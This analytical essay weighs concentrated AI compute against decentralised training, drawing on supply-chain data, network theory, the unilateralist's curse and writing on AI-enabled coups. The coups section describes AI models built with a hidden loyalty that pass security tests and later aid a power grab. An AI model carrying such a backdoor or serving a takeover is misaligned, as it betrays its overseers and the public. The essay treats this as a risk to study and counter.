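# Concentrated computing power as a point of capture, and the case for distributed AI

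## The decentralist claim and the concentration of compute behind it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI), and the chips that supply it. Advanced AI needs a great deal of it, and a small number of companies and states control chip production and the data centres that house the chips. Many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on controlling compute, because a regulator who can monitor and restrict the chips can do the same to the most capable systems. Decentralists, a loose camp with deep roots in the cryptocurrency industry, reply that controls built for safety will work just as well for a government or company with other purposes. They want people to build and run AI on compute that no single party controls. Their critics doubt that AI built this way can match the leading companies' systems, and some fear the consequences if it could.

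Training is the process that produces an AI model. It adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (billions of numbers that together determine how the model behaves), until the model does well on its training data. Inference is the running of the finished model to answer requests. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the largest runs now exceed 10^26 of them. For a sense of scale, take Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at a realistic 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A cluster of 16,000 such chips would need

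$$\frac{10^{26}}{16{,}000 \times 4\times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about six months, to get through 10^26 FLOP.

Running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it. According to a September 2026 op-ed in Observer by an author who works on distributed training, Meta needed more than 16,000 connected chips to train Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, but a single server with eight chips can run it. This gap matters when a developer publishes a model's parameters, known as open weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. Only a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, can afford the 16,000 chips and their successors, but a great many people can afford eight.

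### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The supply chain for AI chips begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) found only one maker of EUV machines in the world, the Dutch company ASML. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival can't appear quickly. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the company sold 535 systems of all kinds that year and took in €32.7 billion. EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion of this, or 48% of the revenue from systems, according to Tom's Hardware. A chokepoint is a stage controlled by so few parties that they can monitor it or cut others off, and EUV lithography is as clear a chokepoint as the chain contains.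 ASML's control may not be complete, since Sastry and colleagues note an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips by other means, though significantly less efficiently.

The next stage is fabrication. Most AI chip designers own no factories and hire a contract manufacturer, or foundry. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung at 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4%. These figures cover all contract work, including chips for phones and power supplies, and TSMC's share varies considerably with how the market is defined. At the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to hold 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. TSMC's share is higher in the narrower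 market for advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues put it at about 90% of the contract market for the finer processes in 2020.

The narrow market is the relevant one for AI, and TSMC's lead there is now contested. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both released products on the newest, 2-nanometre generation in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But those products were laptop and phone processors, and they don't show that either company could take over production of data-centre AI chips.

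Loose figures are most misleading at the chip design stage. The familiar figure of over 90% for Nvidia's market share, given by Sastry and colleagues in 2024, covers only data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia's products will account for about 91% of the mentions of AI chips in research papers that year. Neither figure measures Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute, which also includes the TPUs that Google designs and uses itself. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's compute runs on TPUs. Nearly a fifth of the world total therefore runs on Google's chips rather than Nvidia's, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei add to the non-Nvidia share. In China, Nvidia had 55% of the market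 in 2025 and Chinese makers had 41%, according to IDC figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

Most of the finished chips end up in the data centres of a few very large operators, called hyperscalers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so its figures don't reflect differences in how chips perform on real work.

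Cloud computing, the business of renting out such machines, doesn't show the same upward trend. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 63% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, after 62% and 61% in the two years before. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026 as 26%, 19% and 16%, a total of 61%. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI this year, has reached 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave have 2% each. The two-point drop shows that concentration isn't rising everywhere, but it is weak evidence about AI, since TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) notes that AI-specific services make up only around a third of this market.

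### Owning, renting and forbidding

A share of ownership is easily mistaken for a share of power. Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, and under that rule OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers in the world, hardly appear among the owners. A separate count of users, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), fills part of the gap. These are its median estimates for December 2025, with 90% confidence intervals:

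| Frontier lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five labs sum to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million in January 2026, so the five labs were using roughly two fifths of it. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, though it thinks the top labs may capture a much larger share within a few years. Much of the rest does work that has little to do with frontier models, such as choosing which posts and ads people see on Meta's services.

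A company can also use a chip without controlling it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a cloud company sells a lab's model through its own products, the lab may have no operational control over the machines and no way to switch them to research. Outside investors may own part of a data centre that Epoch assigns to a technology company. Epoch's ownership figures don't give the chips' location, which affects which government's police can enter the site. In these figures, "China" means companies based in China, not the Chinese state, and Epoch estimates smuggled chips separately.

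Decentralists worry about the power to forbid people from using AI, which market share doesn't measure. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government didn't need to own any chips to do this. A company with a quarter of the cloud market can't keep a customer away from AI on its own, because the customer can go to a competitor. Exclusion at the cloud stage requires either several companies acting together or one state with authority over all of them, while at the lithography stage a single refusal is enough. In the cloud, state action is the more serious possibility because the three largest companies are American.

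### Why regulators reach for compute

Compute governance means observing, steering or restricting AI development through the supply, ownership or use of compute. Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for it, and several of them, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They divide the inputs to AI into data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them, and they argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the rest.

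Compute is detectable because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. However, a satellite picture of a building does not show what the computers inside are doing. To learn that, a regulator needs reports from the operator, which start to intrude on privacy.

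Compute is excludable: whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are harder to control once published, because the files can be copied at almost no cost and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips, look up their speed, and express a training run as a number of FLOP, but they have no comparable number for the talent of a research team. They can therefore set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

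The last property is the concentrated supply chain, which reinforces the other three. A regulator who wants to know where the chips go needs to ask only a few sellers.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability and only "medium" for excludability. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the contrast is hard to dispute, and it explains the order in which regulators would like to act. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, small amounts of compute can run it in places nobody monitors. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone can't prevent the gravest harms, and that oversight has to begin while the model is still being built, when the work is large and visible.

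Each of the four properties is just as useful to someone who wants to suppress a competitor or silence a critic. Sastry and colleagues recognise this at least in part, since they list the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance and propose safeguards against it. They and the decentralists agree that the danger exists, but disagree about how large it is and whether rules can contain it without distributing the hardware differently.

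### Distributed is not the same as decentralised

Detecting frontier training depends on the assumption that it happens in one enormous place, and that assumption has weakened. Newer methods let distant groups of chips train one model together, often cutting the data they exchange by a factor of up to 500, according to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. These methods benefit two quite different groups of people, whom policy debates often treat as one.

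Distributed training means training one model on machines in several places, whoever owns them. Training is decentralised when the machines belong to many independent owners and no single party is in control. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" slightly more strictly, only for runs that a central party coordinates. They sort examples by the number of sites and the number of contributing parties. xAI trained Grok 3 with its own compute at a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, so the run was distributed, but OpenAI remained fully in charge of it. INTELLECT-1, a project of the startup Prime Intellect, used chips from many contributors on different continents.

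Even INTELLECT-1 was not fully decentralised. A training run can be centralised in its software, if all updates pass through one server, or in its organisation, if somebody assigns the work and monitors the machines. A run that avoided both would have to let strangers join without approval and check their contributions by cryptographic proof. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had achieved this, although several developers had made it their goal.

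Distributed and decentralised training have opposite effects on who holds power. A hyperscaler that links distant data centres can grow beyond the limits of its local power grid, so distributed training may well entrench the companies that already lead. Decentralised training could offer a counterweight, but it could also leave nobody able to shut down a dangerous system. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall, but they expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because a large company can adopt any method that the decentralised projects invent. Evidence that distributed training works is therefore not yet evidence for the decentralist programme, which its advocates sometimes overlook.

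### The claim and its six premises

Decentralists restated their case after the June 2026 order, and The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* collected their responses. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, said that for people who rely on today's AI companies, "their access to AI is at will" and depends on the companies' pleasure and "the whim of the government". He attributed this to the corporate form that centralised developers take, which he called "highly susceptible to government pressure". He wants decentralised AI as "a counterbalance ... so that we can still have access to AI".

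Illia Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind modern language models and co-founded the blockchain project NEAR Protocol. He took the order as proof that the US government "can ban any US-made internet product on the whim". He proposes running AI models on a permissionless network, where nobody can refuse anyone who meets the technical rules. Encryption would hide users' requests from the owners of the machines.

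Both men have money at stake. CoinFund invests in decentralised training startups, and the token of Bittensor, a decentralised AI network, rose by as much as 30% within twelve hours of the shutdown. Their argument could still be right, but it needs checking, and the same article quotes sceptics from the same industry whose doubts go against their own interest. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the crypto data firm Sentora, said that "the gap with decentralized models has widened and not shortened". Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly expects crypto to help people run existing open-weight models privately, but not to train new ones at the frontier.

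Brukhman and Polosukhin make their case in interviews and don't lay out their reasoning step by step. Their full conclusion is that spreading compute over many owners is a check on power and worth its risks. That conclusion depends on six premises, all of them necessary, which require very different kinds of evidence.

1. Compute is concentrated. Market and ownership counts test this, and they largely bear it out. One company makes the EUV machines, one foundry dominates advanced fabrication, and five companies own most of the AI chips. The concentration is weaker among cloud providers and in the Chinese chip market.

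2. Those who hold a control point can turn it to other ends. The name for this is capture: the use of an oversight power for the ends of its holders, or of a favoured party, instead of its stated purpose. A power may also grow beyond the purpose for which a government introduced it, which is mission creep. Political and economic theory can explain how either comes about, and the wording of a law shows how much room it leaves. Because the premise only says "can", one well-documented case would establish it.

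3. The holders will in fact do so. This is a claim about frequency, and a handful of alarming stories can't settle it. It takes the record of how governments have used chip export controls and how companies have treated their customers, including the occasions when they had the power and left it alone. Where a proposed rule has no record yet, such as a licence for training above a compute threshold, economic studies of who would gain from it have to stand in.

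4. Distributed compute can yield useful AI outside the holders' reach. Completed training runs and benchmark scores test whether the AI is useful, and data on what people actually run test whether anyone wants it. Whether it is out of reach is another matter. A network with a thousand owners still runs on chips that came through the same lithography machines and foundries. Kryś and colleagues add that the newer training methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and so they expect export controls to stay relevant. The premise also covers two separate ambitions. Polosukhin's network for inference needs somebody to have trained and published a good model first, and that somebody may be a large company with a government of its own to answer to.

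5. Such networks survive pressure. No state has yet made a determined attempt to shut down a decentralised AI network, so the nearest evidence is the history of other distributed systems that governments or industries have tried to suppress, such as Bitcoin mining, the anonymity network Tor and the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent. How far that history carries over depends on how much AI resembles them, and AI needs far more specialised hardware than file-sharing does.

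6. The danger of capture exceeds the danger of spread. Qureshi put the opposing case in a sentence: "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos", Mythos being the more powerful of the two models that Anthropic switched off. Tests of what freely available models can do, and the record of their misuse, bear on the danger of spread. Theory bears on it as well, since among many independent owners it may take only one reckless one to do the harm. But no experiment weighs a tyranny against a pandemic. The comparison rests on probabilities that nobody knows well and on how much worse a person thinks one disaster is than the other. It also depends on what else is on offer, because oversight that is harder to abuse would lower the danger of capture without adding to the danger of spread.

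## Theory: why a control point might be captured

The worry that whoever holds a control point can use it for other purposes is older than the dispute about AI. Political scientists developed the best-known version of this idea, called weaponised interdependence, for banks and internet cables. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) set out to explain how the United States could punish foreign companies with no presence on American soil, as it did when it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. They attribute this power to the shape of the networks that carry money and information, since market size and military strength don't fully account for it.

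### Hubs that watch and hubs that refuse

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Many liberal theorists of globalisation expected the ties to multiply until power was dispersed. Farrell and Newman argue that networks usually develop a few hubs with far more ties than anyone else. They draw on a 1999 model by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, in which each newcomer attaches to an existing node $i$ with a probability proportional to the ties $k_i$ that the node already has:

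$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

A node with ten times as many ties as another is ten times as likely to gain the next one, so the gap between them tends to widen as the network grows. Economies of scale and users' tendency to go where other users already are also help widen it, so concentration can arise without anyone planning it.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send payment instructions. In the 1970s the large New York bank that later became Citibank developed its own messaging system. Its competitors in Europe and America feared becoming dependent on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative headquartered near Brussels. By 2016 SWIFT had become a much bigger hub than the one they had feared, carrying more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

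A state with authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also limit or punish other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned.

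To exploit a hub, a state needs both authority over it and domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner comply. It may have the institutions to gather data through the hub but not to cut others off from it. On the internet, American agencies gathered enormous amounts of data from technology and telecommunications companies on their own territory, but the United States did not use its position to cut other countries off. According to Farrell and Newman, it lacked the institutions to do so, and several administrations believed that an open network served American interests better. Decentralists who cite their theory should therefore keep in mind that it explains restraint as well as abuse.

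### What the two effects look like in AI compute

Compute appeals to regulators partly because it is detectable and excludable. These two properties are the panopticon and chokepoint effects, as described by people who expect to approve of whoever uses them. The strength of each effect depends on the stage of the supply chain.

For surveillance, cloud companies are a more valuable hub than ASML or TSMC. ASML knows who buys its lithography machines, and TSMC knows whose chips it makes and how many, but neither can see what anyone does with the finished chips. A cloud company can see who is renting chips, how many they use and for how long, and it can often tell a large training run from ordinary web traffic.

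Refusal also takes effect at different speeds at each stage. Every payment needs a new message, so losing SWIFT affects a bank the same day. A data centre that can no longer buy chips still has last year's, which keep working until they fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity. Refusal at the lithography or foundry stage therefore takes years to have its effect, while a cloud company can end a customer's access in an afternoon. Owning its machines protects a decentralised network from sudden refusal but not from the slow kind, since it will eventually need new chips. Farrell and Newman note that the world oil market offers no single point of control because it has so many sellers. The market in new chips has too few sellers to resemble it, though a large market in second-hand chips might come to.

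ASML, TSMC and the hyperscalers became hubs in AI compute through engineering and investment, without any safety regime, and they would keep their positions if every proposal for compute governance failed. Removing oversight would leave the control points with these companies and with any government that can pressure them.

The second half of the theory gives decentralists a good answer to this. Licences, registers and mandatory reports may not create the hub, but they give a government institutions it would otherwise lack. The surveillance programmes that the United States set up after the September 2001 attacks show how durable such institutions can be. The Justice Department's own lawyers eventually found one of them, STELLARWIND, to be illegal, and the government soon replaced it with others. This is close to a textbook case of mission creep, and a later government would be tempted to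 put a register of every large training run to new uses.

Even so, the same history suggests that refusing to build an institution in quiet times doesn't prevent it from being built later, because governments wrote new powers quickly once they felt threatened. Rules drafted earlier can at least include limits, and Farrell and Newman observe that domestic groups often resist new powers for fear of becoming the next target. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, legal reforms partly restricted the American government's access to its own citizens' data. We can't use network theory to determine in advance whether a particular law will add more power than restraint.

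### AI-enabled coups

The gravest use of a captured control point would be to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would make this easier. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group or even one person might manage a coup, perhaps in an established democracy.

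Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into their models, so that a military robot passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Or senior people in a lab or a government could reserve for themselves AI systems with superhuman skill at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use them to gather power until they can try to seize control openly.

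The third route is why they emphasize access to the strongest systems. A hacking tool is more effective when only one group has it, because defenders are then less well equipped. Compute adds to the imbalance, because a training cluster can also run many copies of the model it trained. The 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 would make 2,000 eight-chip servers, each able to run the model, so whoever controls the training cluster also controls a large AI workforce.

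How dangerous a lead is depends on how AI progresses. Suppose a second developer reaches every level of capability $\tau$ months after the first. If capability grows exponentially at rate $g$, the leader is always ahead by the same factor, $e^{g\tau}$. But AI that speeds up AI research could make the growth rate itself rise. In a simple version, capability is proportional to $1/(T-t)$, where $t$ is the present date and $T$ is a date at which the formula would reach infinity. The leader's advantage is then

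$$\frac{T-t+\tau}{T-t} = 1 + \frac{\tau}{T-t}.$$

If the follower lags by six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.25 two years before $T$ and by a factor of 7 one month before $T$. Real growth would slow down before $T$, and nobody knows whether AI will follow such a curve. But if it does for even a short time, a follower can become unable to resist the leader even if the lag never exceeds six months.

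This diagnosis is awkward for advocates of distributed AI, though it seems to support them. A distributed network guards against exclusive access only if its systems are close enough to the frontier to matter, and when capabilities are improving quickly, that might mean within weeks. The network does little about the first route, since an army of obedient machines stays obedient whatever volunteers run elsewhere. Nor does it reveal a hidden loyalty inside a closed model, which somebody would have to inspect the model to find.

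Davidson and colleagues instead recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several parties. They also recommend that governments oversee those projects more closely than they do now and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would spread access and supervision among institutions but give neither to the general public.

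### Buterin's and Konwinski's cases against concentration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has given the most careful version of the decentralist position. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, as quoted by the crypto publication Unchained, he objected to plans for saving the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His alternative is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He argues that people should speed up technology in general, but above all the technology that helps them defend themselves and does little to help anyone attack.

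Emphasising defence avoids a choice between trusting a guardian and trusting everybody. Air filters that remove a virus work no matter who released it, and software without exploitable bugs resists government hackers as well as criminal ones. If enough of these defences existed, spreading AI would be less dangerous and the case for a powerful overseer would be weaker.

Timing matters because people often develop a defence after suffering the harm, as they did with smog, and this works only if they survive that harm. Buterin thinks AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023) reports that he considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies and deserving of special caution. Jaupi's *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks*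 reports that he has proposed a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing, with hardware that would need several separate approvals to keep running. Although he is a leading theorist of decentralised technology, he is willing to use compute as a control point, provided that no single party can decide whether the hardware runs.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects to the inference that a few companies should therefore decide who may do research at the frontier. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier" and thinks it makes AI less safe, because engineers in fields such as aviation and medicine found their mistakes by letting many people look for them. He adds that good intentions inside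 the labs "are not a governance system".

His historical model is the internet. Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build without asking permission, though telecommunications companies had good reason to want a closed system. This account is accurate, but it covers only the first half of the story that Farrell and Newman tell. By the time they wrote, 97% of intercontinental traffic ran through roughly 300 cables, and a handful of companies dominated commerce on the open web. Open protocols let newcomers enter but didn't stop some of them from becoming hubs.

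Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes its budget wouldn't match those of the largest labs, but hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. The commons would need its own large cluster and somebody to decide who gets time on it. It would increase plurality by adding a strong institution to the few that exist, but it would have little in common with a network that nobody controls.

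### A government, a firm, or both

Arguments about capture often leave the captor vague, even though distributed compute has quite different effects on a government, a firm, and the two working together.

Take the firm first. Farrell and Newman write mostly about states, but the definition in Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, speaks only of "an actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A cloud company or a frontier lab fits this well. Its power over a customer depends on the customer's next best option. If access to its model is worth $V$ to the customer and the best system elsewhere is worth $A$, the customer will put up with any demand that costs less than

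$$V - A.$$

A distributed network that is 70% as good as the leading model therefore removes 70% of the company's leverage, if the customer has no better alternative. This is the most favourable result for decentralists in the theory, because the network can be useful without matching the leading model. It has to match that model only if the company wants to overpower people rather than charge them too much.

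Public oversight restrains a firm of that kind more directly than a rival network does. An inspector with legal powers can enter a lab, examine its models and forbid a practice, none of which a rival network can do. A decentralist who wants to weaken the regulator to prevent tyranny has to explain who would then oversee the lab.

If the captor is a government, where the machines are matters more than how many people own them. Farrell and Newman point out that when hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned have to cooperate before they can use them for coercion. A thousand owners in one country have some protection because they are harder to pursue than one company, but they are all subject to the same law. Ten data centres in ten countries that distrust one another might be harder to capture than ten thousand machines in one country. Decentralised projects tend to advertise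 how many participants they have, which by this reasoning matters less than where their machines are.

Capture by a government and a company acting together is the most worrying case, because each normally helps to restrain the other. Under the PRISM programme, the American government could compel technology companies to hand over records on people outside the country. It also used AT&T's infrastructure, and the company's relationships with other telecommunications carriers, to reach communications that those carriers processed. The government had the legal authority but relied on AT&T for access to the network. An AI lab could go further by giving the government privileged use of its models in return for protection from competitors. Government oversight would then restrain neither of them, because the government would be part of the deal. An outside source of AI would be most valuable in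 this case, but also most vulnerable, because the lab and the government together would have both the motive and the legal power to suppress it.

### Decentralised systems concentrate again

The case for distributed AI assumes that a distributed network stays distributed. SWIFT and the internet didn't, and Farrell and Newman's account of economies of scale gives no reason to think that a network for AI would be exempt. An operator with cheap electricity and thousands of identical chips can undercut a hobbyist with one chip. Farrell and Newman think a blockchain could reduce the chokepoint effect in finance because it has no central authority, but they add that popular accounts underestimate its weaknesses.

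Ethereum's developers treat concentration as a constant threat. ChainCatcher reports that they try to prevent any single codebase from controlling more than half of the network and to resist the dominance of large participants. People have to maintain this decentralisation, and doing so gives them influence. In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider finds a similar pattern, which he calls "implicit feudalism", in online communities where both the software and the culture favour giving founders and administrators nearly unlimited power. A few people can still make a project's important decisions even when its machines are widely distributed.

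*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, argues that spreading control reduces the risk that one compromised component will cause a catastrophic failure. But the system also needs some way to stop anonymous participants from poisoning it with false data, and for this the paper proposes a network of "resource-rich super-nodes" to enforce the rules. The group believes that the system would remain decentralised, but the super-nodes might become a new hub. By the logic of hubs, a government seeking control of the system would first approach whoever ran them.

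In *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers builds a general argument from such difficulties. He is writing about activist groups that want affected communities to own and govern small AI models, not about crypto investors, but several of his objections apply to both. Somebody has to pay for the compute, set the technical standards and settle disputes. An organised minority can capture a community as easily as a company can capture a regulator. He also recalls Karl Marx's complaint against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that a change of ownership can't decentralise production if the production process itself requires centralisation. Training frontier models may be such a process. Crypto projects can meet some of these objections, since tokens can pay for machines and software can enforce some rules automatically, but people still have to decide when the software should change.

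Chalmers favours the tradition of Alexis de Tocqueville and the American federalists, which seeks to deny any one authority complete jurisdiction. He also borrows from Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. One of his examples is the irrigation system of eastern Spain, where farmers' associations divide the water within each canal and a tribunal that has met weekly in Valencia for at least five centuries resolves disputes between them. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarises the lesson as "bounded decentralisation", meaning that local control works only within a framework that defines its boundaries and can intervene when things go wrong.

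Chalmers would give much of the authority over AI to bodies with knowledge of a particular field. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members consider unsafe, and an insurer could charge more for careless use. These bodies also have their own interests, and a profession might well declare a system unsafe because it threatens its members' jobs. To guard against capture, Chalmers wants many authorities, so that a lab can't satisfy them all by winning over one. He leaves the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to states, and he admits that a few labs will still make the most powerful models, however many boards and insurers there are. His framework governs how people use AI but doesn't address the concentration of compute.

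The theory shows that capture is possible and identifies what makes it easier: few hubs, one jurisdiction, existing legal powers, and a lead that others can't overcome. It doesn't show how often capture happens. Farrell and Newman call their two cases a "plausibility probe", and in one of them the United States left the chokepoint unused for years. A coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases.

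## Theory: the unilateralist's curse and permissionless AI

Capture becomes possible when very few parties hold the means to control AI. Spreading those means over many owners creates a different problem, because each new owner is one more person who might, even without malice, do something harmful that nobody else can prevent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who could each carry out the same act, who care only about the common good, and who disagree about whether the act would serve it. The unilateralist's curse is that harmful acts will happen too often if they all follow their own judgement.

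Many people in the mid-nineteenth century, for example, could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, reportedly expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Another of the paper's examples is closer to the dispute about AI. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite whom the public couldn't check. Decentralists object to closed AI for much the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

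### The most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose the act has a true value $V^*$ for the world, which is negative if the act does harm. None of the $N$ agents knows $V^*$. Each forms an estimate $V^* + d$, where $d$ is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful, the chance that a given agent wrongly goes ahead is

$$p = 1 - F(-V^*),$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. If the errors are independent, all $N$ agents hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

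$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

In a simple example, an action has a true value of −1, and agents' estimates of that value have independent errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts only if her error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 58% with five agents and 97% with twenty. It rises because a larger group has more chances for someone to be badly wrong, even if each agent is just as careful.

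The average estimate in a large group would be close to the truth, because estimates are too low as often as they are too high. But the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the person who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

How often agents go wrong depends on the size of the harm compared with the size of their errors. If the true value is −2, a single agent errs only about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty agents acts is 37%. The curse is therefore worst for harms that people find hard to judge. It has almost no effect on good acts. If the true value is +1, the act is prevented only when every agent is too pessimistic, and with five agents the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. A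 world in which anyone can act alone gets nearly all the good acts along with many of the bad ones, so the model is not a decisive argument against such a world.

### Shared errors and reversible acts

Twenty AI companies' estimates aren't independent, since the companies read the same research and may rely on the same safety tests. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real agents have overlapping information, but they leave it out of their calculations because it would make the model far more complex. A simple way to include it is to split each agent's error into a shared part and a private part. The table shows the chance that at least one agent carries out an act with a true value of −1, with the overall standard deviation of the error still at 1.

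| Agents able to act | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

If all the agents make identical errors, twenty of them are no more dangerous than one. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the curse is weaker, but twenty agents are still four times as likely as one to produce the act. Shared errors also make other people's judgement less useful as a check, because a vote among people who trust the same flawed test will repeat the mistake.

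Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder, though not to disappear, when someone can undo the act. The repair costs money, harm may occur before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. In the example with twenty independent agents, the expected loss is 0.97 if the harm is permanent. If somebody always steps in early enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm, and the agents decide as before, the expected loss falls to about 0.1, which is less than the 0.16 expected from a single agent when the harm is permanent.

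### Training, publishing and joining a network

Arguments about open and decentralised AI tend not to distinguish between training a model, publishing its weights and joining a training network. These differ in how many people can act alone and in the chance of undoing a mistake.

Few organisations have enough compute to train a frontier model alone, which limits the curse by keeping $N$ small. Decentralised training would raise $N$ by an amount that depends on how much compute independent groups can assemble. Training is reversible as long as the weights stay with the developer and the model has not yet done damage, because the developer can stop the run or delete the result.

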